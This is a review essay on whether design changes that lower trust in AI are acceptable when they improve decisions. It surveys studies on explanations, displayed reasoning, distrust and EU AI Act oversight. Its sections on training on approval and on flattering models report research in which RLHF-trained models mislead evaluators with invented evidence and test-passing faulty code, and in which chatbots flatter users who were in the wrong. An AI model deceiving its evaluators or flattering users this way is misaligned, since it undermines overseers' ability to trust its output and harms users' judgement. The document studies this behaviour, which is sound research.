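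Ahn and colleagues measured trust by weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the AI's estimate as a share of the distance between that estimate and their own. Learning the outcomes raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by about 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of the four comparisons was significant. Both kinds of chart increased use of the AI when the experiments were pooled, so the charts probably had a small effect. But when feedback showed people that following the AI had made them do worse, they relied on it less when judging the next couple.

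The justifications in the experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues also increased use of the system's answers. When people first disagreed with the system and had no confidence in their own answer, they switched to its answer about 87% of the time with a justification and 71% without. Confident people switched about 14% of the time with a justification and 10% without. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.04 to 4.56.

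Explanations don't always get people to follow an AI. In one study from the imaging review, 45 physicians in a working emergency department had access to a highly accurate AI with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's prediction. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. A busy doctor may have no time to consult an explanation, or may already have decided.

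### Telling right advice from wrong

To see whether explanations help people judge advice, we need separate figures for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues published these figures for the tweets people had first labelled differently from the classifier. The table shows them for the classifier that was 97% accurate, along with *d*′, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong.

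| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that mattered | 32% | 36% | −0.11 |
| Random words | 19% | 17% | 0.08 |
| No highlighting | 26% | 6% | 0.91 |

People who saw highlights on the words that mattered to the classifier said they trusted it less than people who saw no highlighting, yet they accepted six times as large a share of its wrong answers. This is a harmful case of the less expected kind of dissociation, in which stated trust falls while use rises. The data are limited, because the classifier was so accurate that each person saw only about one wrong answer, and each group had around 32 people. The difference could therefore reflect the choices of only ten people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

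*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (Xu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of skin diagnosis, found that the same explanations affected lay people and physicians differently. It tested 623 lay people, who decided whether a mole was cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. Participants saw the AI's prediction either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a written explanation from a language model, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

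The written explanations made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). When the prediction was right, lay people's accuracy rose by 13.4% with a written explanation, the largest gain from any format. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and 14.6% without one. The explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers. If the accuracy figures are percentage points relative to working alone, an AI with written explanations helps lay people only if it is right more than about 61% of the time (21.1 ÷ (21.1 + 13.4)).

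Physicians resisted the wrong predictions better than lay people did. Their diagnoses improved by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference between the two conditions was not significant. Their confidence better matched whether they were right when they had the written explanations. Physicians could check an explanation against their knowledge of skin disease, whereas lay people had little to judge it by except how it sounded.

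Expertise doesn't guarantee this benefit. In the melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' agreement with the AI by 2.4 points overall and by 4.8 points when it was wrong, though the second increase was not significant. If the AI was right on about 81% of the images, as in earlier testing, agreement with its right answers rose by only about 2 points. The clinicians seem to have become slightly more willing to follow the AI without getting better at judging when it was right.

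*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The explanations did not necessarily cause the drop, since a biased AI would probably have lowered accuracy without them, but they failed to prevent it, and explanations are often included for that purpose.

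Only six of the 51 studies in the imaging review directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting an AI's errors. Two found that they did, two found that they made clinicians accept more errors, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians agreed with the AI on 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified.

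Trust ratings are also a poor guide to which explanation will best help people notice an AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, gave its answer with one of two explanations. One listed the main ingredients it had recognised, and the other showed four similar meals with known fat content. People preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they recognised the AI's mistakes better when they saw the similar meals.

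This is a little surprising, because a list could make a mistake quite obvious. In one example, the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon. But people have to compare the list with the photograph, and they may be less likely to do so when the list looks tidy. Buçinca and colleagues also ran a version in which people predicted the AI's answer instead of deciding for themselves. In that version, people trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. A designer relying on trust ratings would therefore have chosen a different explanation depending on which task people had done, and the ratings from the real task would have led to the worse choice.

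### Accuracy

Whether explanations appear to improve accuracy depends on what researchers compare them with. In the imaging review, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions reported an improvement. But the reviewers accepted comparisons with either an unexplained AI or no AI, and when the comparison is with no AI, the improvement may come from the AI's answers rather than the explanations.

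In one of the studies listed as positive, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI, and 88.5% with the AI and a heat map. The AI's answers therefore accounted for 5.2 points of the improvement, and the heat map added 0.8 points, which was not significant.

The melanoma study had almost the same pattern. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cancerous and harmless lesions, was 66.2% for clinicians working alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnoses and 73.2% with explanations added. The increase from adding explanations was not significant (p = 0.34), even though trust, confidence and agreement all rose significantly.

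In a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), explanations did significantly improve accuracy over the AI's diagnoses alone (p = 0.013, with 76 participants). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a small real benefit can be significant in one study and not in another. However, more experienced clinicians gained slightly more from explanations in the first study, while experience made no difference in the follow-up.

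In the speed-dating experiments, the AI was more accurate than most people, so following it more should have helped. People's errors shrank by 14.6% after they saw the AI's estimates alone, by 17.0% with a chart of the factors that mattered in general, and by 15.8% with a chart for the particular couple. The charts had no significant effect on accuracy in either experiment. Since use of the AI increased only slightly, one would expect only a small gain in accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence against any benefit, but it does not support the claim that explanations improve decisions.

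More detailed explanations can make decisions worse. In another study from the imaging review, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations from an AI. The added detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate. Trust did not change significantly, so measuring trust alone would have missed the harm.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should advance. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and others also saw a written rationale for each recommendation. Evaluators complied more with recommendations that came with a rationale, especially a persuasive one, but did not make better decisions.

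Yet the rationales did not improve quality over the bare recommendations, and Lane and colleagues suspect they led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the AI with rationales still beat people working alone. The researchers' abstract reports that it did, while Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a vendor's summary, reports that the rationales removed the gain. In both accounts, the bare recommendations did at least as well as those with rationales.

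### Displayed reasoning

Many current language models reason in writing before they answer, and chatbots often show users some of this text. The reasoning is mainly meant to improve the answer rather than explain it to readers, but it can contain doubts and self-corrections that might help users notice when an answer is weak.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants decided alone whether to hire, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which most affected whether hiring was the right choice. The researchers told participants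 that the AI did not have this rating.

| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement, person has extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People followed the AI more when they saw its reasoning, even when they knew the AI lacked an important fact. Knowing that fact also improved their accuracy less when they saw the reasoning. The length of the reasoning did not significantly affect agreement with the AI.

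In the title, "trust" means agreement. Chen, Gao and Liang asked people about their trust in AI before the task, to check that the groups were alike, but their results are about what people did. The experiment therefore shows that displaying the reasoning increased use. It doesn't show whether reported trust would have risen too, or fallen because people found the reasoning long-winded.

The gain may have shrunk by more than accuracy fell in the second half, because the gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves. Reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when they and the AI had the same information, and that also reduced the gain. The gain was 3.2 points smaller with extensive reasoning than with no reasoning. If reasoning raised accuracy by 1 point in the first half, for example, it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in the second.

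Participants also did not see raw reasoning. The researchers had a model streamline it, so the extensive version followed three lines of thought that all ended in the AI's recommendation. This was realistic, since commercial chatbots also tend to show tidied summaries, but the streamlining may have removed hesitations that could have made participants more cautious.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the term cognitive deference for giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. In the paper's account, whether a person should defer depends on how good the AI's advice is and on her reasons for following it. In the first half of the hiring experiment, for example, deferring to the AI made sense because the AI made better use of the same information than the person did. Deferring became a mistake once the person had important information that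 the AI lacked.

### Explanations people can check

Explanations can improve decisions if they convince people more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 two-choice questions. A user finds its explanations convincing for 63 of the 70 right answers but only 9 of the 30 wrong ones. She accepts those 72 answers and rejects the other 28.

She then accepts 63 right answers and rejects 21 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 84%. Without explanations, she could have got 70% by accepting everything. If the explanations instead convinced her 90% of the time whether the answer was right or wrong, she would accept 63 right answers and reject only 3 wrong ones. Her accuracy would be 66%, which is lower than if she had ignored the explanations and accepted every answer.

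Good explanations need not change her overall trust. When an explanation convinces her, the AI is right in 63 of 72 cases, or 87.5%. When it does not, the AI is right in 7 of 28 cases, or 25%. If her trust in each group of answers comes to match its accuracy, her average trust is 0.72 × 87.5 + 0.28 × 25, or 70%, the same as it should have been before. A study that compared only average ratings would find that these good explanations had no effect.

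The strongest recent result in favour of explanations involved answers that people could check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested four kinds of help for people answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| | AI's answer only | With its probabilities | With an expert's explanation | With an AI-written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
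| Right AI answers accepted | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

With AI-written explanations, people accepted more of the right answers and recovered from more of the wrong ones. The figures in each column imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who saw only its answers did worse than the AI alone, while people who saw its explanations beat it by 12.5 points. They also rated the AI-written explanations most favourably overall for understanding, clarity and trust. All four parts of the claim seem to hold at once here.

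This probably depended a lot on the task. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. A lay person looking at a photograph of a mole can't check a statement about its borders this way. People also initially rejected more than a third of the AI's correct answers, so they had much to gain from relying on it more.

A checkable task is not enough, though, since explanations did not help with law school admission questions in the older experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The newer experiment may have found a benefit because its explanations were better written. It was also small, judging from its statistics, with roughly 80 to 90 participants, or a little over 20 for each kind of help, so the true benefit could be much smaller than 24 points.

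Explanations can also help by giving people a reason to doubt the AI's answer. An ordinary explanation supports only that answer, so people who have no objection of their own have nothing to weigh against it. Of the two studies in the imaging review that reduced clinicians' acceptance of errors, one added deliberate friction and the other presented contrasting explanations, like opposing arguments in court. Srinivasan and Thomason reduced over-reliance by giving highly trusting users reasons why the answer might be wrong.

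When an explanation shows that an AI relied on weak grounds, such as the snow behind the wolves, users can learn that a whole class of its answers is unreliable, much as participants did from the warnings in the experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. Users need to know enough to see that the grounds are weak. Most people know that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, but fewer would notice that an AI had relied on an irrelevant feature of an X-ray.

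Checking explanations also takes time. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* describes a study in which 12 medical experts assessed an AI's suggestions for using existing drugs against other diseases. Explanations made the experts more accurate and more confident, but also slower, because they compared the explanations with what they already knew. A design that rewards quick decisions could easily remove this benefit.

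### What researchers can claim

Most of the disagreement about explanations would disappear if papers named what they had measured and what they had compared it with.

| Finding | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| In a survey, people who find a system more transparent trust it more | "Perceived transparency goes with stated trust" |
| Ratings are higher for one kind of explanation than for another | "People trusted the AI more with this explanation than with that one" |
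| In an experiment, ratings are higher with explanations than without | "Explanations raised stated trust" |
| Agreement, switching or weight of advice is higher with explanations | "Explanations made people follow the AI more" |
| Acceptance rises significantly more for right advice than for wrong | "Explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong" |
| Decisions are more accurate than with no AI | "The AI and its explanations together improved decisions" |
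| Decisions are more accurate than with the same AI unexplained | "Explanations improved decisions" |

For the studies above, these wordings are more modest than many of the titles. The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues supports "explanations raised stated trust" and "explanations made people follow the AI more", but both findings need caution because everyone saw the explanations last. The hiring experiment supports the claim about following the AI but not the one about stated trust. The LSAT experiment supports "explanations improved decisions" for people answering questions they could check.

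Each claim should also include who used the AI and how often it was right. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, written explanations improved lay people's skin diagnoses when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. To know which effect will apply to its patients, a hospital has to find out how often its own AI makes mistakes.

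## Is lower trust a problem if decisions improve?

Lower trust does no harm if people had trusted a system too much and keep using it, but it does if they stop using a tool that was helping them or start ignoring its good advice. Researchers can rarely tell from a single experimental session which will happen.

### When distrust is deserved

Jacovi and colleagues argue that developers should want people to distrust an AI that can't do what they need. They call distrust warranted when the AI's failings cause it. Trusting a system more than it deserves leads to misuse, and trusting it less leads to disuse, so a fall in trust is a gain as long as trust doesn't drop below what the system deserves.

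They also suggest a test of how far trust is warranted. Researchers measure trust, make the system better or worse, and measure it again. The more the rating changes, the more it depended on the system's real quality. The first chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues came close to this test, although they compared separate groups. A bad record clearly lowered people's willingness to follow the chatbot only when they learned the correct answers.

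A fall in trust can be in the right direction without being warranted in this sense. The medical search engine in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was wrong half the time, so people had reason to trust it less. But its hedges appeared at random, and they would probably have lowered trust in an engine that made no mistakes too. A warning can produce warranted distrust only if it appears where the mistakes are.

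Philosophers also defend distrust. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that it is rational not to defer to an AI that has a poor record or has not proved reliable on the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, justified distrust protects people from harm but may harm the reputation or self-respect of those they distrust. This second harm matters between people but hardly arises with a software tool, though its maker may lose sales.

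The encyclopedia also describes the view that trusting someone means, in part, not checking up on them. If that is right, a design that makes people check an AI's answers lowers their trust by definition, and the fall in trust is part of the improvement.

Better decisions may also benefit someone other than the person who distrusts the system. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a health insurer that uses an AI to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. Even if the AI passed every technical test, a customer would have good reason to distrust the way the company uses it, which they call healthy distrust. They also think human overseers need some distrust, because people intervene in a system only if they expect that it could fail.

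But distrust doesn't necessarily make people better judges. Paaßen and colleagues cite psychological research in which distrust made people more alert to misinformation but also more likely to disbelieve true claims. In signal detection terms, that sounds more like a higher threshold for accepting advice than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. To distrust an AI's diagnosis sensibly, a person needs something else to rely on, such as medical experience. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) recommends a healthy amount of distrust alongside trust, to prevent both overtrust and disuse.

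### When people give up on a tool

A design that improves decisions more can do less good overall if more people stop using it. Suppose a tool raises its users' accuracy by 6 points and 5% of them quit each month. The average user stays for 20 months, so the total benefit per user is 6 × 20 = 120 point-months. A more cautious version raises accuracy by 10 points, but 10% of users quit each month, so the average user stays for 10 months and the total is 100. A one-session experiment would still favor the cautious version, because it would measure the accuracy gain but not how long people keep using the tool.

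Quitting a tool is a loss only if people do better with it than without it. In the medical experiment, people without the AI search engine were at least as accurate as those who had it, so users would probably have lost nothing by abandoning it.

Some evidence suggests that an AI's mistakes discourage people from using it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. In two of them, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was performing about as well as expected. Other studies found clinicians dismissing alerts or reluctant to adopt a tool.

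If an AI is right 95% of the time, 64% of users will see at least one error in their first 20 cases (1 − 0.95²⁰), and 95% will see one in their first 60. If people stopped using the tool after a single visible error, it would lose nearly all its users. Telling users in advance how often to expect errors might keep some of them from leaving, since Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault.

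People can also keep a tool but stop following its advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, describe real deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so patients' outcomes did not change. An AI can correct a doctor's mistake only by disagreeing with her, so it can't correct any if she rejects all advice that conflicts with her own view. Across the 45 studies in their review, clinicians who started with a negative attitude to AI generally accepted less of its advice.

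Low trust may also sustain itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account in which distrust, like an emotion, draws people's attention to evidence that supports it. A doctor who distrusts an AI may notice its mistakes and overlook its successes, and if she stops using it, she won't see any more successes.

People could plausibly abandon a tool when a design lowers their trust but improves their decisions, but the evidence here doesn't show that they do, and how often it might happen is unknown. Finding out would require following the same users for months, and Strong and colleagues found that researchers usually rely on short-term measures. In the large surveys of developers and the public, use rose while trust fell. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians followed medical guidelines more and more closely over two weeks with an AI tool.

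### Training on approval

A developer worried about losing users may try to make the AI more appealing. Many language models already learn partly from human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This rewards whatever people approve of, including wrong answers that look right.

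In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of this problem. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

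The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies, and the other used people's evaluations of arguments for particular answers.

| | Questions, chatbot preferences | Questions, evaluations of arguments | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
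| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after training | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. If it did not change, the extra approvals of wrong answers equal half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in the evaluators' error rate. For programs, this is (14.3 + 14.4) ÷ 2, or about 14 points, which is the entire rise in approval. For questions, it is about 8 points of the 9.4-point rise with chatbot preferences. With evaluations of arguments, it is about 11 points, more than the whole rise, so evaluators must also have approved fewer right answers. Their error rate there was 58.5%, worse than guessing at random.

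The trained model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on each program after the model's training (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which shows that the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

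The models had about seven billion parameters and were much weaker than current ones, so the error rates may not apply to current models. For programs, the reward also only approximated human approval. The model scored well if its program passed the two simplest tests, because the students tended to check programs that way. No one rated their trust in the models. Still, the experiment shows that approval can rise without an increase in correctness, which is a reason to suspect that stated trust could too.

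### Flattering models

In more recent experiments, researchers asked participants about trust directly. Many of these experiments concern sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models accounts of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models replied that the writer was not at fault.

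In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more candid one. People who got flattery felt more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.3 and 0.5 points respectively. Yet they trusted the flattering AI more, rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

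It is easier to tell whether participants' judgement got worse in the imagined conflicts, where it could be compared with an outside verdict. In the real conflicts, flattery made people surer of themselves, but some of them may have been right. Both experiments also compared two kinds of AI without including a group that used no AI, so part of the difference may come from candid replies improving judgement rather than flattery worsening it.

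*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes results from Rathje and colleagues. After talking to agreeable models, people held more extreme views, felt more certain of them and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also judged the agreeable replies higher in quality.

Confident wording may please people for a related reason. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that a person who speaks confidently puts her reputation at stake, so her confidence is some evidence that she is right. A model trained on readers' preferences can learn to sound confident even when it is wrong, without risking its reputation in the same way.

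In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied an AI that is more candid than usual. They used instructions to make "objective", mildly flattering and strongly flattering versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and compared them with the ordinary model. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the strongly flattering version.

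About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary model. But neither the quality of their finished emails nor how often they changed their opinions differed significantly between versions. The objective version therefore lost some trust without measurably benefiting its users, perhaps because these tasks gave it little chance to resist pressure to accept false claims, which is its main strength. Its manner may also have reduced trust, in which case a politer version could be just as accurate and more trusted.

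Trust, approval and the effects on users are separate results:

| | Stated trust | Approval or preference | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, training on approval | Not measured | More answers approved | More wrong answers accepted |
| Cheng and colleagues, flattering against candid AI | Higher | Higher quality ratings, more willing to return | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
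| Naveed and Fain, objective AI against ordinary model | Lower | Less satisfying, less respectful | No significant difference in writing quality or how often opinions changed |

Cheng and colleagues warn that these preferences give developers an incentive to make models more flattering, but the evidence for that is mixed. Naveed and Fain found that neither flattering version earned significantly better ratings than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. A developer who followed those ratings would have a reason to avoid the objective version but no reason to add more flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also reports little sign that users' choices push models towards more harmful flattery. In its experiment, talking to a measurably sycophantic model still made people more accurate on average, although a candid model could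 help more.

Ratings can also mislead developers when the system doesn't flatter its users. If the developers of the medical search engine had chosen the version that people most intended to trust, they would have rejected the first-person hedges that made users more accurate.

### Uptake and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has aims that can raise or lower trust in AI. Article 1 lists promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI among the law's purposes, along with protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can override them, understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

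The Act promotes the uptake of trustworthy AI, but a trust score can't show whether a system is trustworthy or whether people use it. A polished interface or flattery can raise the score, and people use systems they distrust. Paaßen and colleagues note that workplace rules or the conditions for receiving welfare can leave people no choice. To measure the uptake of trustworthy AI, a regulator needs evidence of how well the systems perform and records of who uses them.

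A high trust score might be a warning sign in an overseer, but a low one doesn't show that she is doing her job. She may distrust the system and approve its output anyway because she has 200 more cases to get through. She may also understand automation bias and still be subject to it. A more direct check is to plant known errors among her cases and count how many she catches. With 50 planted errors, the margin of error on her detection rate is at most about 14 percentage points. She should also see correct cases, or she could achieve a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything without the test revealing it.

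Researchers seldom collect this kind of evidence. Only 57 of the 140 healthcare studies measured trust. Of those, 41 asked people how much they trusted the AI, 17 observed behaviour and six checked whether trust matched the AI's correctness. Strong and colleagues recommend using all three measures together, and they see a gap between the oversight policymakers expect and what studies test.

### A rule for each case

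Whether to accept a fall in trust depends on how much users trusted the system at first, how much harm each kind of error does and whether people can stop using the system.

Developers should not assume that users start out sceptical. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), researchers who designed visual explanations of AI partly assumed this, but people's trust now ranges from critical to over-reliant. Users' earlier decisions are the best evidence of how much they trusted the system at the start. Users who accepted most of the system's wrong advice probably trusted it too much, and those who rejected most of its correct advice probably trusted it too little.

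A warning that lowers accuracy can still be worth having if it prevents the more harmful errors. Suppose a warning leads people to accept 6 fewer wrong answers in every 100 but reject 12 more right ones. On two-choice questions, their accuracy falls by 6 points. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the warning prevents 18 units of harm and causes 12. It would break even if accepting a wrong answer did twice as much harm.

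Clinicians already adjust their trust to the stakes. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. The psychologists were willing to rely on an AI for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, provided there were safeguards such as alerts for suicide risk. They also wanted regular data on its performance, which would give them reason to trust it more or less.

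If a change lowers trust and reduces the total harm from errors, developers can use this table to decide what to do next.

| | People can stop using the system | People have to use it |
|---|---|---|
| They trusted it too much | Keep the change if they do better with the system than without it, and track how many are still using it months later | Keep the change, and plant errors to check that people still catch them |
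| They trusted it too little | Keep what improved decisions, but show people the system's record and warn them about likely errors before they leave | Find out whether they are ignoring right advice or following advice they believe is wrong, and give them a way to object |

If the change increases the total harm, developers should drop or redesign it, whatever happens to trust.

Most systems have some users who trust them too much and others who trust them too little, so developers should apply the rule to each group separately. Suppose 60 users trust a system too much and 40 trust it too little, and a new warning lowers everyone's rating by one point. The average also falls by one point, but that drop could be an improvement for the 60 and a problem for the 40. Showing the warning only to people who have been accepting wrong advice would keep most of the benefit.
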